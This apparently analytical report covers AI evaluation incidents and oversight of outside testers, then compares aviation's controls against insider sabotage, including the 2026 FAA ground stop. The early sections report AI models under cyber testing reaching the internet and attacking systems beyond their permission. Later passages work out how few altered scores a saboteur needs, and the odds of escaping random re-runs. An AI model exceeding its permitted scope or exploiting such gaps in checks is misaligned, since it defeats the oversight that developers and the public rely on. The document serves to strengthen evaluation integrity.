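The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, and the company found them on 24 July. Irregular reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Its monitoring tools were little help because they flag attacks, and attacking was part of the models' task.

Reading a sample of transcripts would probably have failed too. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. A better check would have been to test the environment with a program that tries to reach the internet before every run and cancels the run if it succeeds. Such a program can find an open connection on the first day, however rarely the models use it.

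The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar problem, but it had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. OpenAI reports that the tests began on 25 July and that some models went beyond the systems they had permission to attack. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI acted much sooner than Anthropic and Irregular did partly because it was monitoring the network.

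AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

### Four developers, one tester

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a start-up that top laboratories trust to test their most advanced systems. Sharing a specialist tester has advantages, because it builds better environments with practice and can compare different developers' models on the same tasks. But sharing also makes a common-cause failure possible. One company's mistake affected four competing developers, and a saboteur in the same position could have distorted all four sets of results.

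Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July and told Irregular, the contractor it shared with OpenAI, on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Any developer using the faulty environment during those five days would have run the same risk without knowing it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later and much larger search found four incidents, all in evaluations that the same partner, Irregular, had built. This suggests that a developer would learn more from auditing its few most important testers closely than from sending all its testers the same questionnaire. It doesn't prove that Irregular is less careful than other testers, since Irregular may have run more of the difficult exercises in which a model would look for a way out.

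### Bringing the examiners inside

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm while the developer is still using it internally. Many risks also depend on the developer's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo Research therefore wants "embedded evaluators", outside examiners who work inside the developer with much the same access as its employees. Apollo Research hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its argument about timing is sound.

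Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same on 12 September. The arrangements that followed differ:

- **Anthropic:** CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the withheld information.
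- **OpenAI:** thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that the company signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The terms support that view. OpenAI gives each evaluator access according to what its assessment needs, which is a reasonable security rule but narrower than what Altman promised. Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something,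 so readers would at least know that a gap exists.

OpenAI presents these agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Unlike an evaluator, who tests the model, an auditor typically checks whether the company has followed its own rules. An auditor who confirmed only that the tests took place would miss an altered score.

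California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The act does not require an independent audit, so a developer could comply by reporting that outsiders played little part.

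### Who vets the examiners?

An outside evaluator with employee-level access is an insider, so a laboratory has good reason to check who that person is. But the laboratory could also use this check to keep out a critic. If it rejects an evaluator as a security risk, the public can't easily tell whether the risk was real. Evaluators who want to be invited back may also soften their findings without being asked.

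CNA notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. It also cites Reuters reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

Giving examiners read-only access can resolve part of the conflict. They may need to see training records, monitoring data and internal discussions, but they seldom need to alter them, and they can run experiments on a copy of the model. Read-only access removes most opportunities for sabotage, although an examiner could still steal secrets. The risk of sabotage is therefore a weak reason for a laboratory to withhold documents.

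Vetting examiners is harder to separate from choosing them, but it could help to have an independent body, such as a government agency or a jointly funded office, check examiners' identities and backgrounds and assign them to laboratories. A laboratory could object to a particular examiner, but it would have to give the body its reasons, and the body would publish the number of objections. The laboratory would keep some protection against impostors but lose much of its power to select friendly reviewers. This arrangement would be slower, and the body could come under political pressure.

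### Protecting the isolation and the record

Any change to a test environment's isolation should require approval from both the testing firm and the developer. In the Irregular cases, a second signature alone might have achieved little, since the developers already believed the connection was off. As with the two-person rule for maintenance work, the benefit depends on whether the second person would notice a problem, so the developer's engineer should test the connection rather than read a form.

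Digital signatures can reveal whether someone has changed a test result. The computer that runs the test attaches a signature to each result as soon as it appears, using a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If someone later changes a fail to a pass, the signature no longer matches. This works only if the person who might alter the scores can't use the key, and it doesn't help if the result was already false when the computer signed it.

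If an analyst suppresses a finding, there is no altered score to detect. To guard against this, the developer and the tester can agree beforehand on a numbered list of runs and require a signed result or a written explanation for each one. An analyst could still describe a disturbing result in bland language, but couldn't omit the run without anyone noticing.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that each evaluation leave a record of the version, the configuration, who approved it and what changed. If a tester discovers a faulty setting months later, it could use the record to tell each client whether the fault affected that client's runs. The record would also help an investigator trace a saboteur's changes, provided the saboteur couldn't edit it.

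A developer can catch dishonest human graders by secretly mixing in answers that trusted staff have already marked. Nuclear plants check their drug-testing laboratories in a similar way, by sending them disguised samples. If a grader falsifies 10% of their marks at random, 20 pre-marked answers have an 88% chance of catching at least one false mark (1 − 0.9²⁰). A grader who falsifies marks on only one subject, such as biological weapons, will escape detection unless some of the pre-marked answers cover that subject.

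### Re-running a sample

A second team can also repeat some of the tests. Suppose a tester's employee has altered 10 of 500 results, and a second team re-runs 50 chosen at random. The first altered result has a 450 in 500 chance of being left out of the sample. If it is left out, the next has a 449 in 499 chance, and so on. The chance that the sample misses all ten is

(450/500) × (449/499) × … × (441/491) ≈ 0.345.

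The second team therefore has about a 65% chance of including at least one altered result. A larger sample helps, but a saboteur who changes fewer results is harder to catch:

| Altered results among 500 | Chance of catching one with 50 re-runs | With 130 re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 26% |
| 5 | 41% | 78% |
| 10 | 65% | 95% |

A saboteur may need to change very few test results. Suppose the developer's policy demands stronger safeguards if a model solves at least 100 of 500 tasks, and the model solves 104. Changing five successes to failures lowers the score to 99. If the developer re-ran 50 tasks chosen at random, it would miss all five changes about 59% of the time. The developer should therefore re-run many more tests when a score is close to a threshold.

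These figures assume that repeating an honest test always gives the same result, which isn't true of most AI models. If 5% of honest results change on a second attempt, 50 re-runs will produce two or three mismatches without any tampering. Ten altered results would add only about one more mismatch, so the second team couldn't tell whether anyone had cheated.

Re-scoring the saved transcripts avoids this problem. The second team applies the scoring rules again to the model's original answers. Where a program does the scoring, the team can easily re-score all 500 results, and any mismatch needs an explanation. Re-scoring would catch an employee who altered scores but not one who tampered with the environment or the transcripts, so the developer still needs some full re-runs. The second team should do these in an environment that a different firm built, because the first firm's environment could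 reproduce the same sabotage.

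## Which aviation practices work against insider sabotage, and which carry over?

Airlines have long used independent checks similar to re-running an AI test. US rules forbid airlines to let mechanics inspect their own work on parts whose failure could endanger a flight. This rule guards against mistakes, as do the rules on signed records, drug testing and confidential reporting. Airports also have badges, searches and security rules for repair firms to guard against the few people who intend harm.

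### Badges, searches and repair firms

In December 1987, David Burke, a dismissed USAir employee, took a gun onto a flight run by the airline's subsidiary, Pacific Southwest Airlines. USAir had not taken back his staff identity card, and he used it to get past the passenger checkpoint. He shot the pilots, and all 43 people on board died. US authorities then tightened the rules on screening airline staff and recovering credentials from people who leave.

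Anyone who works unescorted in the secure areas of a US airport now needs a badge, whoever employs them. Before issuing one, the airport uses the applicant's fingerprints to check for certain crimes in the past ten years. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also checks the person's details against terrorist watch lists, and repeats the check for as long as they hold the badge. A badge holder convicted of one of those crimes has 24 hours to report it and give up the badge.

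The airport must also collect the badges of people who no longer need access, and audit its badge system at least once a year. If too many badges are missing, it has to revalidate or replace the rest. Other operators could benefit from copying that rule, because it allows for some failures in offboarding but sets a limit on them. But a yearly audit would be very unlikely to catch a card like Brian Howard's in time.

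Security staff cannot tell from a badge what its holder will do. In August 2018 Richard Russell, a ground worker for Horizon Air, took an empty airliner from Seattle-Tacoma airport and died when it crashed. He had passed his background checks, and his job gave him a reason to be near the aircraft.

Searches of airport workers drew more attention in 2014, when investigators found that a baggage handler at Atlanta had carried guns into the airport for an accomplice to take on flights to New York. In April 2023 the TSA ordered airports to search workers at random for weapons and explosives. Several airport operators sued, and in *City of Billings v. TSA* (2025) the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them. The court held that the TSA should have invited public comment before amending airports' security programmes to require the searches, but it did not rule on whether they work.

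Random searches work best against people who have to bring something in repeatedly. If an airport searches 5% of entries, a worker who carries in one bomb has a 5% chance of being searched, while a smuggler who makes ten trips has about a 40% chance of being searched at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Searching a mechanic who sabotages an aircraft with his ordinary tools would turn up nothing suspicious.

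Airlines send much of their heavy maintenance to outside repair stations certified by the FAA. The TSA's security rules for these firms, 49 CFR Part 1554, date from 2014 and are narrow. A repair station on or next to an airport must keep anyone from flying away in an unattended large aircraft. It must also name a contact for the TSA and verify the backgrounds of that person and of anyone who holds the keys. The rules don't require background checks on mechanics who don't hold keys, although those mechanics may also need airport badges. If a firm doesn't correct a security deficiency, the TSA can have the FAA suspend the certificate it needs to do the work.

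### Checks on the work itself

An airline that hires an outside firm remains responsible for the condition of its aircraft. Under 14 CFR 121.369, the airline's manual must list the jobs that need a "required inspection", including any that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong part. Under section 121.371, the inspector must be trained and authorised, and can't be the person who did the job. The inspector answers to a separate inspection unit, so a manager in a hurry to return the aircraft to service can't simply overrule the inspector.

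The inspector also has to be independent in practice. In January 2003, Air Midwest Flight 5481 crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people on board. The airline had outsourced its maintenance to a contractor, which used mechanics from another firm, and one of them had incorrectly adjusted the controls for the aircraft's pitch. The inspector had not done the work himself, but accident investigators found that he had been training the mechanic on that job and had let him skip some steps, so his check was not really independent.

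Mechanics must also sign for their work, and federal rules forbid false entries. A signature shows who took responsibility but doesn't prove that the work was done. In 1996 mechanics at SabreTech, a contractor for the airline ValuJet, signed for fitting safety caps to oxygen generators, although nobody had fitted them. ValuJet carried the generators as cargo on Flight 592, where they caused a fire, and all 110 people on board died. A saboteur would sign too, but investigators could start with his signature. A licensed mechanic who signs falsely also risks his livelihood.

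FAA rules also forbid an airline to use anyone for safety-sensitive maintenance who isn't in a drug and alcohol testing programme. Rules from December 2024 extend this to foreign repair stations that work on US airliners and give them until December 2027 to comply. A clean test is weak evidence that someone won't commit sabotage, as it is at nuclear plants, but the rule's reach is worth copying. An airline can't lawfully use an untested mechanic employed by a subcontractor at any tier, whereas a water utility depends on each firm to copy a clause into the next contract.

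Confidential reporting is the practice least suited to catching a saboteur. Since 1976, aviation workers have been able to report mistakes and hazards to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before the FAA sees the reports. Workers who report their own unintentional violations within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection excludes crimes, and NASA passes reports of crimes to the authorities with the names attached. A worker could use the system to report a worrying colleague, but it exists to find patterns across many reports, and an urgent warning has to reach someone who can cancel the colleague's badge.

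### What caught the mechanic at Miami

On 17 July 2019 Abdul-Majeed Marouf Ahmed Alani, a mechanic employed directly by American Airlines, tampered with a system on an airliner at Miami that gives the pilots flight data such as their speed. The aircraft was about to leave for the Bahamas with 150 people on board. An error message appeared as the pilots increased power for take-off, so they abandoned the take-off and returned to the gate.

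Mechanics found the tampering when they examined the aircraft. Investigators then reviewed security video, which showed a man with a limp at the aircraft, and colleagues recognised him as Alani. Alani told investigators that stalled contract talks between his union and the airline had hurt him financially, and that he wanted overtime. He said he had not meant to harm anyone. He pleaded guilty, and in 2020 a court sentenced him to just over three years in prison.

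The aircraft's own fault detection and the pilots' caution prevented a possible disaster, and neither depended on anyone suspecting a mechanic. His badge and background checks had not stopped him. A required inspection probably wouldn't have helped either, since inspectors check work that somebody has ordered and recorded, and nobody had ordered his. The video and the colleagues helped only afterwards, when the airline knew that someone had tampered with the aircraft but might not otherwise have learned who.

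The case came to light because the fault was immediately noticeable. If Alani had caused a slower failure, the airline might have treated it as wear.

### Two people in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not get back in because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the September 2001 attacks to keep hijackers out.

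Three days later the European Union Aviation Safety Agency advised airlines to keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot took a break, a flight attendant usually came in. In 2016 the agency relaxed the advice and let each airline assess the risks and decide for itself. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017.

The main reason was that the second person added new risks. The cockpit door had to open more often and stay open longer while people changed places, which gave a hijacker in the cabin a more predictable opportunity to enter. More people gained access to the cockpit, and any of them could be the threat. An attendant who can't fly may also fail to recognise a dangerous command or be unable to undo it. As in the two-person calculation for maintenance, adding someone who wouldn't otherwise have access can increase the overall risk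 if that person rarely stops an attack.

US airlines kept two people in the cockpit before the crash and still do, so the European reasoning has not persuaded everyone. Such crashes are too rare to compare the results of the two approaches.

Europe's later rules concentrate on the pilots, requiring a psychological assessment before they start flying for an airline and support programmes in which they can confide in colleagues. French investigators found that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for Lubitz two weeks before the crash, but the airline did not know. He had reason to hide his illness because disclosing it could have ended his career. A contractor's technician who would lose his badge for admitting to depression has a similar reason to hide it.

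### One router in Arkansas

Neither of these saboteurs worked for a contractor. The nationwide ground stop of November 2026 did involve a contractor's engineer, and although it was apparently not sabotage, it shows how closely he was watched.

On Friday 13 November, an L3Harris engineer replaced an old router at a remote FAA radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris is the successor to Harris Corporation, Howard's employer. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reports that the company has run the FAA's telecommunications network since 2002.

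The work triggered about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. These overwhelmed older equipment and disturbed radio and radar data at 17 of the FAA's 22 high-altitude control centres. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports that the trouble at times affected both primary and backup lines. This was a much larger common-cause failure than the fire at Chicago.

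MeriTalk reports that the trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The FAA halted departures at 3:54 p.m. and let them resume at 8:15 p.m., according to the Hindustan Times. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that about 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and that controllers used the radios and radar that still worked to land them safely.

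The FAA counted 12,462 cancellations that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines, while the flight-tracking service Flightradar24 counted just over 4,700. The FAA's figure covers all operators and includes flights that the ground stop didn't directly affect. The Straits Times reports that the disruption affected 1.5 million passengers over three days.

L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where someone had replaced similar equipment about three weeks earlier. Technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers.

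The next day, before anyone knew the cause, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said officials had found no sign of an attack. The absence of an outside hacker would not by itself rule out an insider, but later evidence also points to a technical failure. The equipment at Amarillo had caused trouble too, and El Dorado had a fault in its fibre-optic line that the engineer didn't know about.

It was the second nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 2001, according to PASS (2026), the union that represents FAA technicians. A contractor's mistake also caused the first, in January 2023. The Hill's *FAA identifies contractor involved in outage that cause nationwide ground stop* reports that staff of Spatial Front accidentally deleted files while synchronising a live database of flight hazards with its backup. The FAA withdrew the access of everyone involved while it investigated.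 Withdrawing access is sensible if someone may have acted on purpose, but it also gives contractors' employees a reason to hide mistakes.

L3Harris was also involved in a regional failure in 2025, when an outage stopped flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours. The FAA blamed another company's data lines but also faulted L3Harris for not ensuring that the backups worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*.

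### Who was watching the engineer?

*FAA Beefs Up Security At Chicago Center* (Midwest Flyer, 2016) lists the controls on contractors that the FAA announced after the Chicago fire. They mainly concern who gets in. A March 2025 memo loosened control over what contractors do once they are inside.

This account of the memo comes from a CNN report that Scripps News carried. Under the memo, contractors notified the FAA of maintenance instead of requesting permission, and the work would "proceed without FAA approval". An FAA liaison would still evaluate the purpose and likely impact of each job, but CNN's unnamed sources said a handful of liaisons handled thousands of notifications. The sources attributed the change to a shortage of FAA technicians and pressure to modernise quickly.

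L3Harris gave notice of the El Dorado job on 9 November, four days ahead. An FAA technician let the engineer into the site. Accounts of what happened next conflict:

| | FAA | PASS | L3Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Did anyone assess the risk beforehand?** | Yes, according to its head, Bryan Bedford | Nobody asked the employees it represents to do so | Gave CNN no details |
| **Did the FAA technician watch the work?** | Bedford said he monitored it; a later statement said escorts aren't there during work on L3Harris's equipment | No; his orders were only to let the engineer in | Gave CNN no details |
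| **Had oversight become weaker?** | No; the memo changed only the priority of the work | Yes; the engineer worked without meaningful oversight | Has not addressed this publicly |
| **What caused the failure?** | A faulty fibre line, an installation the engineer forced through, and a hidden weakness in the network | Has stressed the missing risk assessment | Two incompatible types of router, made worse by the move from copper to fibre |

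The FAA's later statement agrees with the union that the engineer worked alone, which largely settles the question of who was watching. The dispute about the risk assessment remains open, and both sides could be right if someone outside the union did the assessment. The FAA has not said who did it or what the result was. Schlappig (2026), in *Yikes*, reports the union's view that the ground stop was avoidable, but an assessment would have prevented it only if it had led someone to spot the weakness in the network or move the work to a quieter time.

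L3Harris had a reason to say little during an investigation of its own work. In its fullest account, a statement of 30 November, L3Harris (2026) said that years of testing had not revealed the incompatibility. The company promised better monitoring and said it had asked the router's manufacturer to change the software. It did not mention the escort or the memo.

A former FAA technician told CNN that he always called the controllers before leaving a site to ask whether everything still worked. Nobody has established whether the L3Harris engineer made such a call. He had been gone for hours when the FAA called him back to remove the router, and the agency had to find someone to let him in again.

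### What officials told Congress

On 1 December Bedford told a House committee that technicians had first tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. WSVN reports that on 13 November the engineer again had trouble configuring it because of the fault in the fibre line, and "ultimately forced it through". This sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line and into the rest of the network.

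Duffy put more blame on the contractor when he testified to a Senate subcommittee the next day. Head Topics' *Duffy seeks stricter FAA contractor oversight after Nov 13 air traffic control*, a summary of other outlets' reports, quotes him as calling the problem "our vendor's error" and blaming the way the router was set up. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which made the new device, told Burke that the device had worked exactly as configured (*L3Harris Technologies*, 2026).

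These explanations differ mainly in which step in the sequence of events they emphasise. A faulty line could have led the engineer to force an installation, which exposed an incompatibility that no test had found. HPE also says nobody has asked it for a software change, so L3Harris may have asked Cisco, which made the older routers and has not commented.

Duffy also accepted some responsibility, telling the senators that the FAA must give its contractors "more stringent oversight", according to Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026). Senator Tammy Duckworth asked whether the contract required L3Harris to hand over its system logs. Attack of the Fanboy's *What caused the Nov. 13 FAA nationwide ground stop?* reports that Duffy had not seen the exact wording and said he could not demand the logs because L3Harris owned them.

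That answer matters more for sabotage than the argument over routers. If an L3Harris engineer had caused the flood on purpose, the best evidence might have been in the company's own records. Duffy had already complained that he could not cancel a network the company owned, according to WXXI News' *FAA* (2026). An operator that doesn't own its network can still negotiate for copies of the logs, preferably before an incident.

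A good record also could not replace watching the work. Officials said that technicians had installed the same type of device at least 68 times without trouble, although the problem at Amarillo casts doubt on that count. Even 68 perfect installations would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 4%, and would be no evidence of what an engineer could do if he wanted the installation to fail.

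No published account describes an independent inspection of the router at El Dorado before the engineer left. To tamper with the router, a saboteur given the same assignment would have needed only four days' notice and someone to unlock the door.

### Is aviation's record about safety or security?

No US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. That record alone does not show that aviation's rules prevented such crashes, or that the same rules would protect a data centre from sabotage.

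One objection is that the record is about safety, not sabotage. Airlines improve because mistakes recur, people report them, and the next training course covers them. Saboteurs are too few to affect the statistics. Alani and Russell both acted during those 16 years, and neither harmed a passenger. A saboteur can also study the rules. If, for example, required inspections cover 80% of mechanics' dangerous mistakes and catch 90% of those, they stop 72% of dangerous mistakes but none of the sabotage by a mechanic who keeps to jobs that inspectors don't check.

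The objection holds for confidential reporting, which depends on honest workers, and for drug tests, which detect drug use rather than sabotage. It is much weaker for equipment checks, because a faulty sensor reading looks the same to an inspector whether wear or a person caused it. At Miami, the error message appeared even though a person had caused the fault.

Airlines can also make it harder to avoid inspection. If inspectors with the same skill checked a random tenth of the remaining jobs, the well-informed saboteur in the example would face a 9% chance of discovery each time. That is low, but he could no longer choose a job he knew nobody would check. A list of required inspections also restricts him to less important jobs, as long as the operator has correctly judged which jobs matter.

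### What AI facilities would have to change

Aviation's practices depend on conditions that AI companies can't take for granted, such as licensed workers and a regulator that can stop a firm from working:

| Practice | What it depends on | AI data centres | AI testing | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Badges and recurrent checks** | Government records and a body that can withdraw access | Partly: badges, but seldom continuous government checks | Rarely: many graders work remotely | Legal access to recurrent checks for the most sensitive jobs; identity checks in person |
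| **Random searches** | A doorway and a list of forbidden objects | Yes, but ordinary tools can do the damage | No, for remote work | Use searches mainly against theft and explosives |
| **Security rules for outside firms** | A certificate that a regulator can suspend | No | No | Certification of maintenance and testing firms, with duties that cover sabotage |
| **Independent inspection** | Parts that someone can inspect, and time to do it | Mostly, for power and cooling; less so for built-in software | Yes for isolation and scoring; partly for human grading | A list of critical jobs, and an inspector who can delay a restart or a release |
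| **Signed records** | A named person with a licence or reputation to lose | Partly: some trades need a licence | Signatures are possible, but evaluators need no licence | Individual accounts, and penalties for false entries |
| **Drug and alcohol testing** | A law that reaches every subcontractor | Seldom | Seldom | Copy the reach for vetting and departure notices, not necessarily the tests |
| **Confidential reporting** | A neutral recipient and protection for the reporter | Not across the industry | Not across the industry | An independent body that accepts reports from contractors' employees |
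| **A second person present** | Someone competent who already has access | Possible, at a cost | Possible for changes to the test environment | Choose the second person for skill as well as clearance |

Independent inspection is the best candidate to carry over, because an operator can adopt it without a new law. It may be easier in a data centre than at an airline. An aircraft can't fly while a mechanic has an engine open, but a hall with a spare cooling pump can keep running while an inspector tests the pump a contractor has just repaired. The inspector should work for the operator or a firm other than the contractor, and should not have trained the person who did the work.

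In AI testing, isolation checks and re-scoring by a second team are also forms of independent inspection. The main obstacle is the schedule, because a developer with a release date does not want to hear that a test must start again. Airline inspectors face the same pressure when an aircraft is waiting, so the rules limit who can overrule them. Evaluators need that protection in writing because the client who wants the release also pays them.

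Nobody can inspect some AI work the way a mechanic inspects a bearing. Operators can detect later changes to a server's built-in software or a model file by comparing it with an approved copy or checking its digital signature, but neither check can establish that the training run was free of tampering. There is not yet a reliable way to rule out tampering by examining a finished model's weights, so the operator needs controls on the code and data from the start.

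Aviation's regulator is harder to replace in AI. The TSA can have a negligent repair station's certificate suspended, and every US airline has to respect the suspension. Large AI developers could refuse to use maintenance or testing firms that lack an agreed certificate, and a few developers doing so might cover much of the market. But they would be setting rules for firms they depend on for speed, and a voluntary scheme couldn't stop a competitor from hiring a firm that had lost its certificate.

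At El Dorado, the engineer was retrying a job that had already failed once, and he continued when it started going badly again. Operators could immediately adopt a rule that a technician must stop after a failed installation and get approval from an engineer at another firm before retrying. The contract should pay the technician for the visit whether or not the installation succeeds, or he will have a reason to force the next one through.
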